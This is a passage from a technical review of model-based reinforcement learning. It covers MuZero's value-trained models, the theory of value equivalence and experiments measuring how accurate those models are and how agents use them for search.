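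Several successors have restored the constraint on latent states that MuZero left out. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that rewards, values and policies are too weak a training signal when experience is scarce. Their agent, EfficientZero, has an additional loss that trains it to bring each predicted latent state close to the encoding of the later observation. It averaged 194% of the human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep this loss in an agent that controls simulated humanoid robots. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) split the latent state into one vector per object and train the model to predict each object's next vector.

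## The value-equivalence principle, 2020 to 2022

MuZero's loss lets the latent state leave out anything that does not affect rewards, values or policies. In their 2020 theory of value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues worked out how much a model can leave out before planning suffers. This depends on which policies the agent will use the model to evaluate and which value estimates it will update along the way.

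### The definition

A model $m = (r, p)$ consists of expected rewards and transition probabilities. Together with a discount factor, it determines a Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ for every policy. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The models $m$ and $\tilde m$ count as value equivalent for these two sets if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

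The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be the rough estimates that a planner computes before it reaches its final answer, and do not have to be the true values of any policy.

Suppose an action earns no reward and always leads to state Y, but a model predicts that it leads to X half the time and Z half the time. Let the function $v$ give X, Y and Z the values 0, 1 and 2. The real next state has value 1, and the model's average is also $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both updates give 0.9, so the model and the environment are equivalent for $v$, even though the model never predicts Y.

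If the value of Z rises, making the function $v' = (0, 1, 4)$, the real update is still 0.9, but the model's update is now 1.8. An agent using the model to compare this action with another worth 1.2 would make the wrong choice.

### From many equivalent models to one

Adding a policy or function to the sets puts another condition on the model, so the set of equivalent models shrinks or stays the same. The true model meets every condition, so it always remains in the set if it belongs to the class of models under consideration.

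If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model meets all the conditions. For a policy that always chooses action $a$, updating a function that is 0 everywhere gives the reward $r(s,a)$. Updating a function that is 1 at a single state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere gives $r(s,a) + \gamma p(s'|s,a)$. Together, the two results determine the transition probability. If the agent's models are too limited to represent the true one, none of them meets all the conditions.

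In the example with X, Y and Z, agreement on $v$ requires $p_Y + 2p_Z = 1$. Because the probabilities also add up to 1, X and Z must be equally likely, and any model of the form $(q, 1-2q, q)$ agrees with the true model on $v$. The true model has $q = 0$ and the wrong one has $q = \tfrac12$. Requiring agreement on $v'$ as well adds the condition $p_Y + 4p_Z = 1$, which holds only if $q = 0$.

Requiring a model to give correct Bellman updates for more policies does not always constrain it further. The Bellman update averages over actions, so a model that gives correct updates for two policies also gives them for any mixture of the two, even if the proportions vary by state. A model that gives correct updates for one policy per action ("always up", "always down" and so on) therefore gives them for every possible policy.

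Grimm and colleagues state a similar result for functions, that a model correct for every function in $\mathcal{V}$ is also correct for all their linear combinations (their span). However, this step of their proof works only if the model's rewards are right or the coefficients add up to 1. Otherwise an error in the reward can cancel an error in the transition. Suppose the real action earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1, while the model predicts a reward of 0.9 and a next state worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, both updates give 0.9. If all the state values double, the real update becomes 1.8 and the model's stays at 0.9. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, restate the result for coefficients that add up to 1.

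How fast does the set shrink? Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent already knows the rewards. Let $\Pi$ contain $m$ policies, none of which is a state-by-state mixture of the others, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain $k$ linearly independent functions. The set of equivalent transition models then has a dimension of at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right)$$

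where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The dimension is the number of values that one could still vary freely. The proof writes the conditions as a system of linear equations and subtracts the number of independent equations from the number of unknowns.

With three states, two actions and two policies, the bound is 12 for one function, 6 for two and 0 for three. The model has six rows of three probabilities, one row for each state and action. Each row sums to 1, so only 12 of the 18 probabilities are free, and a bound of 12 does not restrict the model at all. The bound is loose because the proof does not use the row sums. When they are included, one function that varies between states removes one free number from each row and leaves at most 6. A second function usually removes the rest, as $v'$ did above.

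The bound is more useful for showing how policies and functions combine. Each new function adds conditions for every policy in $\Pi$. If there are fewer independent policies than actions, no number of functions can determine what every action does.

A planner changes its value estimate as it works, so a learned model must agree with the true model on more than the first estimate. Grimm and colleagues show that planning gives the same result with either model if every update stays within the span of functions on which the two agree. An agent's own limits can also shrink the set of functions on which the models must agree. For example, if an agent sorts 250 states into ten groups and stores one value per group, it needs only the probabilities of moving into each group.

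### When the most likely model is the wrong one

The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the transition probabilities that make the recorded transitions most probable. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it finds the true probabilities, and the learned model is equivalent to the environment for every purpose. If the model class is too small to contain the true probabilities, maximum likelihood finds an approximation without regard to which errors affect values.

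Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1, including when it stays there. States 2 and 3 both lead straight back to state 1, so they have the same value, and an action in state 1 matters only for how likely it is to keep the agent there. Each model in the restricted class has one parameter per action, the probability of moving to state 2, and divides the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

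| Probabilities from state 1 | Action a: stay | to 2 | to 3 | Action b: stay | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model fitted by maximum likelihood matches the probability of moving to state 2 exactly. As a result, it assigns staying a probability of 0.3 under action a and 0.4 under action b, so the agent chooses b. The agent then arrives in state 1 every 1.6 steps on average instead of every 1.4, and loses an eighth of its long-run reward. The value-equivalence loss measures only the error in the Bellman updates, here for a function that is 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The model trained with this loss is badly wrong about states 2 and 3, but the agent using it correctly chooses a.

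No model in this class is exactly equivalent, because the chance of staying cannot exceed 0.5. If the real probabilities for action a were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an exactly equivalent model would exist, but maximum likelihood would still pick the model with a 0.3 chance of staying.

Grimm and colleagues then compared the two losses in three small environments: Four Rooms, a 68-square grid with a reward in one corner; Catch, a 250-state game in which a paddle intercepts a falling ball; and Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In each, they recorded a million random moves, trained models of limited capacity on them, planned with each model and tested the resulting policy in the real environment. They limited capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrices, which in effect forces every transition through a small number of intermediate clusters. In Cart-pole,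 where the models and value functions were neural networks, the other method minimised the error in the predicted next state.

Across 30 runs per setting, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in Four Rooms and Catch at every capacity tested, with the largest gains where capacity was most restricted. They also did better in most of the Cart-pole comparisons. In one set of experiments, the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ were the true values of randomly generated policies, calculated from the real environment, which gave the value-equivalence loss information that maximum likelihood did not have. The other set is a fairer test because it used functions available to the agent, either the agent's state groupings for value estimation or five randomly initialised networks, drawn afresh at each training step.

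### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 theory left open which functions to choose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the choice by looking at many updates in a row. Two models are order-$k$ equivalent if $k$ applications of the Bellman operator give the same result under both. As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less, and in the limit every function turns into the value function of the policy. A model $\tilde m$ is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if

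$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of the policy in the model and $v_\pi$ its value in the real environment.

This is a weaker requirement than agreement on every single update. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and one action, which moves the agent from one state to the other. The agent earns 1 for leaving A and nothing for leaving B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. A model in which the agent never moves, but earns 0.526 per step in A and 0.474 per step in B, has the same values, since $0.526 / (1 - 0.9) = 5.26$. Two consecutive updates from any starting function also give the same result in the model and the environment, but a single update may not.

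Grimm and colleagues use rings of this kind, with any number of states, to prove that the set of equivalent models can grow with the order. So the set need not shrink to the true model alone, even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. For example, if an image has a background that never affects values, a proper value-equivalent model can keep it fixed, whereas ordinary value equivalence for all functions would require the model to predict how it changes.

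A learner can check the condition with one update in the model instead of infinitely many. If that update leaves the real value function $v_\pi$ unchanged, repeated updates will too. Since repeated updates always converge to the model's own value function, that function must equal $v_\pi$.

Such a model is good enough for optimal planning if it gives the right values for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. If the model's best policy were not the best in the real environment, some other deterministic policy would have a higher real value in at least one state. But the model gives both policies their real values, so the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the first being the model's best. Removing even one policy from the set can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal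 one.

Experiments in a 104-state version of Four Rooms showed how far such models can stray from the real environment. Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several orders, and the trained models differed more from one another at higher orders. In one proper value-equivalent model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment does not allow. The errors had to cancel out over a whole route for the values to stay correct. When the researchers limited the models' capacity, matching only deterministic policies led to better plans than also matching randomised ones, presumably because more of the models the agent could represent met the looser condition.

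### What MuZero's loss guarantees

The same paper connects this theory to MuZero. For a single policy $\pi$, the loss for proper value equivalence measures how far $K$ updates in the model shift the policy's real values. Grimm and colleagues show that, for some constant $C$,

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{MuZero}}\right] \;\ge\; \left\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \right\rVert^2$$

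where the average and the norm both weight states by how often the policy visits them. If MuZero's loss fell to zero, the right-hand side would have to be zero as well, and the model would have the correct values for $\pi$ in the states it visits.

The argument starts from the fact that an average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error. MuZero's loss squares the error on each recorded sequence, so a low loss means that the predicted rewards and values are also close to the real ones on average. At step 0, before any imagined move, the loss compares the value estimate $v$ with the return over the next $n$ real steps, and this limits the distance between $v$ and the true value function:

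$$\lVert v - v_\pi \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi^n v - v \rVert}{1 - \gamma^n}$$

Each update shrinks any error in $v$ by a factor of $\gamma$, so the accuracy of the model's predictions from $v$ limits how wrong its predictions from $v_\pi$ can be.

The derivation simplifies MuZero a good deal. It replaces the original loss with squared errors, leaves out the policy term, treats the search's value as the network's own, and assumes that the largest value error is not much greater than the typical one. The bound is also very loose, since $C$ is at least 4,700 with $\gamma = 0.997$, five imagined steps and ten-step returns. Random rewards loosen the bound further. If a reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the best prediction is 1, which is exactly right on average but still leaves a squared error of 1 in MuZero's loss.

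The more serious limitation is that the result concerns one policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic ones. A model can have the right values for a single policy and be useless for choosing actions. Suppose, as in the example with A and B, that every action leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)v_\pi(s)$ per step. The values are correct, but all actions look equally good. MuZero's loss would penalise this model because it compares each predicted reward with the real one for the action taken. MuZero's training therefore constrains the model more than the theorem captures, though it would take experiments such as those of He and colleagues to determine how much more.

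Nobody could train on all deterministic policies, since even the 104-state Four Rooms has about $4 \times 10^{62}$ of them. Grimm and colleagues instead stored up to 128 earlier versions of MuZero's policy and value function during training, and added a loss that trained the model to predict the values of those past policies too. After 500 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, the median score was higher than with their unmodified MuZero. The modified agent did better in 32 games, worse in 21 and the same in four ($p = 0.044$ across all games). Its average score rose from 27,530 to 141,725 in Seaquest but fell from 79,425 to 54,093 in Wizard of Wor. With only three training runs per version, the evidence is modest, but it supports a change the researchers derived from the theory beforehand.

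### Value-aware losses before and since

The idea of fitting a model to its use in estimating values is older than the term "value equivalence". Amir-massoud Farahmand, working with Barreto and Daniel Nikovski, proposed value-aware model learning (VAML) in 2013 and developed it further in 2017. An agent that is still learning does not know which value function it will end up with, so VAML minimises the error for the worst function in a given set. Farahmand's iterative version of 2018, IterVAML, uses the agent's current estimate $V$ instead:

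$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[V(S')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[V(S')\right]\right|^2$$

The loss compares the average next value under the model with the average next value in the real environment, so it is zero exactly when the model is value equivalent for $V$. Farahmand's papers mainly concern how to minimise such losses and how much error to expect from limited data, whereas Grimm and colleagues describe the set of models that would solve the problem.

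In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) group IterVAML and MuZero's value loss into one family of losses, which differ in how many steps the model simulates and how many real steps go into the target. With no simulated steps, the loss is the same as in ordinary model-free value learning.

They also found a flaw that appears when the loss is computed from samples of a stochastic model. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0 or 2 with equal probability. A perfect model draws its outcome independently of the real one, so the two differ by 2 half the time, and the average squared error is 2. A model that always predicts 1.5 has the wrong average, but its error is $\tfrac12(1.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 1.25$. The wrong model gets a lower loss because the loss increases with the spread of the model's predictions as well as the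 error in their average.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting their variance. The loss causes a related problem, which is harder to fix, when it also trains the value function. It pulls the values of different possible next states towards one another, even when the model is perfect, so they recommend training the value function with an ordinary model-free or model-based loss. The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can give the right one-step values even in a random environment, but in their experiments, random models with the corrected loss did better than deterministic ones in some environments.

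Exact equivalence is rare in practice, so Grimm and colleagues in 2022 allowed an error of up to $\epsilon$ in each update. If the model's one-step update of every deterministic policy's value function is within $\epsilon$ of the real update, the model's values for those policies are within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the real ones. The best policy in the model then falls short of the real optimum by at most twice that amount. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2, compared with a discounted total of 100 for an agent that earns 1 at every step.

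Tolerating errors also changes which functions are best to use. Under exact equivalence, adding functions to $\mathcal{V}$ brings the model closer to the true one. But a model with little capacity may fit a large set badly, and in some of the 2022 experiments an agent with such a model did better by fitting fewer functions more accurately.

Value-aware losses have practical weaknesses too. *λ-models* (2023) notes that they can be too unstable to train a model on their own, especially with continuous states and actions. They also cannot correct a model for events missing from the data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model, written as program code, that matched the real environment to within $10^{-9}$ wherever the researchers had tested it, but was nearly worthless for planning because it lacked a rule that the tests never triggered. Reweighting the test errors by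 their effect on value would not have helped, because the missing rule caused no errors on those tests.

Other researchers have adapted the principle to other problems. The Bellman update averages over outcomes, so it treats a certain value of 1 and an even gamble between 0 and 2 as equivalent, which would not suit a cautious agent. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this problem. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the principle to agents that learn from recorded data how to reach goals. It treats two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for a given goal, so the model only has to predict some state with the right value.

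### Do the earlier networks fit the principle?

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues argued that value equivalence underlies the success of value iteration networks (VINs), the Predictron, value prediction networks (VPNs), TreeQN and MuZero. On their reading, each of these trains a model to reproduce a different kind of Bellman update:

| Network | Update that the model should reproduce | Policies | Functions |
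|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | Several greedy updates in a row | Greedy at each step | One value function |
| Predictron | Weighted mixture of multi-step returns | None to choose from | Values for several reward signals |
| TreeQN | Best return over sequences of actions | Greedy over the whole sequence | One value function |
| VPN | Return after a given sequence of actions | Sequences the agent took | One value function |
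| MuZero | Return after a given sequence of actions | Sequences the agent took | Parts of the value and policy outputs |

They present the table as a conjecture that leaves out many details. It fits the Predictron, VPN and MuZero well, since all three train imagined rewards or values against real returns. It fits TreeQN less well, since TreeQN's basic loss compares only the total at the root of the tree with a target. An error in a predicted reward can then cancel an error in a predicted state, as in the example of the reward of 0.9.

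VIN fits the value-equivalence principle worst because its main training loss compares actions rather than values. Tripling all the internal rewards does not affect the agent's choices but changes the Bellman updates, so the original and tripled models are not value equivalent. Training on actions selects models that lead to the right actions, which is a looser condition than value equivalence.

The theory also takes the states as given, whereas the Predictron, TreeQN, VPN and MuZero learn their latent states at the same time as the model. Grimm and colleagues left open whether value equivalence could also guide the learning of states.

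They suggest that MuZero may perform better because it is the only one of the five with many policies and many functions. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot test it, because MuZero also had a far larger search and much more computation. All five networks came before the theory, and some of the same researchers worked on both. The principle helps describe what most of the networks' losses have in common. The experiment with past policies is better evidence that the principle can guide the design of new networks.

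### Equivalence without search

Value equivalence is a relation between two models. It determines which models would be good enough for an agent to plan with, but it does not require the agent to plan. The Predictron can have an accurate model in this sense without ever comparing two courses of action.

The principle also gives limited help in deciding whether a model-free network contains a model. Accurate action values constrain the rewards and transitions through only one equation for each state and action. With three or more states, many different transition models usually satisfy these equations, just as many models agreed on $v = (0, 1, 2)$. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies how to recover a world model from an agent's action values, policy and rewards. Recovering a model this way would show that those quantities constrain it, but the network might still have computed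 them without using a model.

An agent can train a model for value consistency and then act without it. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier work on value equivalence dealt only with state values, and usually in agents that search. They gave a model-free agent a transition model that predicts latent states several steps ahead. A loss brings the action values computed from each predicted state close to those for the real state that followed, with the observed return as the target for the action the agent took. This training is meant to improve the encoder that turns images into latent states. When the agent plays, it encodes the current image and chooses an action using the resulting action values, without predicting any future states.

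## Tests of what MuZero's model knows, 2020 to 2026

If MuZero's training loss fell to zero, its model would give the correct values for the agent's own policy. In practice the loss stays above zero, and search also requires predictions for moves the agent rarely makes. Several research groups have therefore trained MuZero agents and measured where the model is accurate and how much the agents depend on searching with it.

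### Search during training and during play

MuZero uses search to produce targets for the policy network, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose the finished agent's moves. Hamrick and colleagues tested these uses separately in eight environments. Five were games: Ms. Pacman, Hero, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go, and Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. The other three were simulated control tasks: swinging up a two-jointed pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand.

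In the following table, scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%. Agents that did not run a full search to compute training targets still used the model to look one step ahead. Agents that did not search to choose moves followed the policy network.

| Search for policy targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves in testing | Median score |
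|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Better targets and better data each raised the score by about 20 points, and together they raised it by about 44. Searching during play added the last 10 points, but only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly. Even in Sokoban, which researchers often use to test planning, a trained MuZero loses little without its search.

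Agents trained with search trees only two moves deep learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go.

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents more search than they had used in training. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so errors in the model were not the main obstacle. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent cannot otherwise see.

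The value network was a weak point. In one test, the agents used breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of what the policy network recommends. Their scores fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five steps of this search try each of the five available actions once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. This agent did much worse than one that followed its policy network. The simulator's predictions were exact, so the values of states reached by unlikely moves must have been wrong.

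Search also did little to help agents generalise. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but further simulations lowered scores. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. Guez and colleagues had treated generalisation as evidence of planning when they tested the DRC. MuZero does plan, but most of its ability to generalise has to come from its policy and value networks, so generalisation is weaker evidence of planning in other agents.

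### Predictions for unfamiliar moves

He and colleagues tested the model more directly by comparing its predicted rewards with real ones. They trained 20 to 30 agents in each of three environments: Cart Pole, Breakout and a version of Lunar Lander without randomness. For a state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, they defined the error as

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

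Here $r$ is the real reward for each action, and $\hat r$ is the reward the model predicts when it starts from the encoding of $s_t$ and follows the same actions. The measure leaves out the value network, so good value estimates cannot make a bad model look accurate.

A policy can lead to many sequences, so the model's error for a policy is the gap between the average real total and the average predicted total. If the model's prediction is 1 too high for one sequence and 1 too low for another equally likely one, the errors cancel, as value equivalence allows.

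Even by this lenient measure, the model was accurate only over short horizons. For the policy that had collected the training data, the error started close to zero and grew with each step. He et al. measured it up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same number of steps the model was unrolled in training.

They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions, which gives 256 sequences for each state. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and produced less data about the alternatives.

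Errors about a better policy that the agent has yet to find are more serious than errors about absurd action sequences it will never try, which may not matter. Jinke He and colleagues saved copies of each agent throughout training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the evaluation covered only five steps, too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three environments, but the pattern was similar.

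These errors limit how far planning can improve the policy, because a search leads the agent to a better policy only if the model predicts higher rewards for it. He et al. ran tree searches with the learned model and with the true rules, and with and without guidance from the policy network. To focus on the model, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model.

Without guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance and enough simulations, it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true rules did. It never outperformed the policy network in Breakout.

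This test is harder on the model than MuZero's normal search. Random play consists mostly of moves a trained agent would avoid, and in Lunar Lander it could continue for 128 steps, although training had rolled the model forward for only 10. The same agents played substantially better with their normal search than when they sampled moves from the policy network. That looks like a larger benefit than Hamrick and colleagues found, but the value network may account for part of it. By the end of training, the search also used a low temperature in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so the agents chose their preferred moves more consistently.

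The policy network speeds up the search and also steers it away from moves the model predicts badly. In MuZero's scoring formula, a move's prior probability multiplies its exploration bonus, so among untried moves, one with a probability of 1% gets a fiftieth of the bonus of one with 50%. The search therefore spends little time on moves the agent rarely makes, which are the ones the model predicts worst. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues confirmed that the guided search stayed closer to the policy network's choices and that the model made smaller errors along the paths it explored. They showed this in only one simple environment, but it fits the failure of breadth-first search, which had no policy prior to protect it from errors in the value network.

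The protection also makes the search conservative. If the policy network gives a good move a low probability, the search will seldom visit it, and even when it does, the model's estimate of the move's value may be wrong. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it a richer representation of values and policies, much as a built-in tree does for TreeQN.

### Imagined and encoded states

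De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined the latent states directly. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real state is the car's position and velocity. They gave the agents a latent state of four numbers and plotted it in three dimensions.

Training bent and stretched the grid of positions and velocities but largely preserved it, even though the loss has no term for either quantity. Low-value states ended up on one side of the plot and high-value states on the other. Some states that are neighbours on the real grid but have very different values ended up far apart. They are also many moves apart, because the car cannot get directly from one to the other. MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so value and distance in moves are correlated, and the plots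 cannot show which of them shaped the latent space.

De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run as two curves in MuZero's latent space. They made the first by encoding every real observation, and the second by encoding only the first observation and then applying the dynamics function repeatedly with the same actions. The curves lay in different regions of the space even though they represented the same run, and the researchers saw this repeatedly in other runs. MuZero's loss does nothing to prevent this drift. As a result, what the prediction function learns about encoded states may not carry over to states produced by the dynamics function, which wastes data.

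The model was still useful despite the drift. The MountainCar agents, trained on only three imagined steps, could solve the task when they saw a real observation every ten steps and relied on imagined states in between. This is consistent with the errors that He and colleagues found, because here the model only had to predict states along the agent's own well-practised route.

To reduce the drift, de Vries and colleagues added a loss that pulled each imagined state towards the encoding of the real one. The loss made agents learn faster in MountainCar, where reward comes only at the goal, but did not clearly help in Cart Pole, where rewards are frequent. In a single test run, one agent trained with this loss still solved MountainCar with 200 steps between observations.

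Ye and colleagues built a similar loss into EfficientZero. The loss compares the imagined state with the encoding of the real observation after passing both through extra layers. Training holds the encoding fixed and moves the imagined state towards it. For each imagined step, the encoding provides at least a few hundred numbers to learn from, while the reward and the value provide one each.

On 26 Atari games with two hours of play each, removing the consistency loss cut EfficientZero's mean score from 194% of the human level to 88%, and its median from 109% to 34%. Removing either of the agent's other two additions lowered the scores less. Ye and colleagues also froze the trained networks and used a decoder to redraw the screen from latent states. The decoder could redraw the current screen whether or not the agent had trained with the consistency loss, but it could redraw later screens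 from imagined states only if the agent had. Without the loss, the imagined states may still have held the information in a form that the decoder could not read, as one would expect if they had drifted, so the failures do not prove that the information was missing.

Other experiments found less benefit. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the strength of a consistency loss and an image-reconstruction loss in Go and Breakout, and found no clear trend in performance. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a MuZero that reconstructed its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results did not change. The extra losses probably matter most when rewards or data are scarce. With plenty of both, MuZero can learn to play well even if its imagined states drift.

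### Training on imagined experience

MuZero's loss never corrects the model on most of the paths that a search explores. Dyna, an older method, uses such paths by training the value function on experience the model generates, while leaving the model unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with value-equivalent models in 2021. It sped up learning in small random problems, but it worsened performance in Sokoban and several Atari games when added to Muesli, a relative of MuZero that computes its training targets by looking one step ahead. Other researchers had used the same approach successfully on Atari with a model trained to predict observations, which suggests that the value-trained model was part of the problem.

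The self-consistency update, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed instead, changes the model and the value function together. The model imagines several steps with actions drawn from the agent's policy, and in its simplest form the update reduces

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\left[\hat r^{k+1} + \gamma\, \hat v^{k+1}\right]_{\text{fixed}} - \hat v^{k}\right)^2$$

Suppose the first imagined state has an estimated value of 4, and the model predicts that the next move will bring a reward of 1 and lead to a state worth 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. Dyna would only raise the value network's estimate for the first imagined state. The self-consistency update can also adjust the transition into that state, so that the model produces a latent state with a higher value.

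The update modestly improved the median score across 57 Atari games and also helped in 9 × 9 Go, with or without tree search at test time. It worked considerably less well when the model replayed the actions the agent had actually taken, so much of the benefit comes from covering new paths. But it also helped an agent that used its model only as an extra training task and never planned with it, which means some of the benefit comes from a better representation.

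The self-consistency update can spread errors, as the Predictron's consistency update can. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the initial reward estimates in small problems, it deteriorated faster than Dyna because the errors could reach the transitions and then the values.

### When outcomes are random

Most of these environments were deterministic or nearly so. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proved in *λ-models* that MuZero's value loss can lead to the wrong value function in a stochastic environment, even if the model is perfect.

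Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the game then ends with a reward of 0 from X or 2 from Y. A perfect model also draws X or Y with equal probability, but independently of the real outcome. When the model draws X, the loss compares the value of X with the reward in the recorded game, where the agent was in Y half the time. The average target is therefore 1 for X, and likewise for Y. The correct values, 0 and 2, give an average squared error of 2, whereas a value of 1 for both states gives an error of 1.

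MuZero's full loss also trains the value of each real state from its own encoding, which pulls X's value back towards 0 and Y's towards 2. If both terms have equal weight, X settles at 0.5 and Y at 1.5. An agent choosing between X and a guaranteed reward of 0.3 would wrongly choose X.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the effect by adding noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. All their agents maintained their performance with a little noise. At the highest noise level, the agent with MuZero's loss did no better than one whose model was trained without a value-based loss. The performance of the agent with Farahmand's IterVAML loss, which trains only the model and leaves the value function to a separate update, fell less.

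Voelcker and colleagues showed in 2025 that a deterministic model like MuZero's avoids this bias. In the example, the model predicts a single latent state Z with the average value of 1, while X and Y can keep their own latent states and values. The agents in the 2023 humanoid test seem to have used deterministic models, so this bias may not explain their poor results.

The later experiments support this account. On small random problems, a MuZero-style loss failed to train the values of a stochastic model, even when the environment was deterministic, because the model's predictions were very uncertain at the start of training. Correcting the model's loss for its own variance and training the values separately gave the most accurate values, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. The correction also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoids, but it made less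 difference on simulated dogs. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dogs even though the simulator has no randomness, so their advantage there cannot come from predicting chance events. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that stochastic models make it harder for the value function to exploit errors in the model.

The proof that a deterministic model can be sufficient covers only one step of lookahead. Suppose the agent must make one more move, which earns 2 if it goes left in X or right in Y, and nothing otherwise. An agent that sees where it has landed always earns 2, so the correct value for Z, ignoring the discount, is 2. But if the search continues one move beyond Z, the model can only predict the average reward for each move, so the estimate for Z falls to 1.

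A consistency loss can reduce drift, but it can also make values less accurate when outcomes are random, because it pulls Z towards the average of the encodings of X and Y. If the encodings are −1 and 1, and the value network gives a latent state $z$ the value $z^2$, then X and Y both have a value of 1, but the average of their encodings has a value of 0. Voelcker and colleagues point out that the consistency loss and the value loss favour the same prediction only if the value is a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant.

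### Uses of a value-trained model

A model trained this way is suited to comparing moves over a few steps in familiar situations, if a policy network keeps the search close to moves the agent already makes. This is enough to improve the training targets and training data, which together account for most of MuZero's benefit from search. It is unreliable for judging policies unlike those that collected its data, or for long, unguided searches.

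Value-trained models have had mixed results as a source of imagined experience. Training on imagined experience, as in Dyna, made Muesli perform worse. But in 2025 Voelcker and colleagues trained agents to control simulated dogs and humanoids, using value functions that learned from equal amounts of real and imagined experience. Their models had a consistency loss, which Muesli's lacked. An imagined latent state is a dependable description of what the agent will see only if an additional loss has tied it to later observations.

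Changing the goal would probably also cause problems, although none of these experiments tested this. If an agent has only earned rewards for opening blue doors, MuZero's loss doesn't require its model to track red ones. When the reward moves to the red doors, the agent may need to learn a new model as well as new values. A model trained to predict observations would be more likely to represent the red doors already.

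## Plans found inside the Sokoban agent, 2024 to 2025

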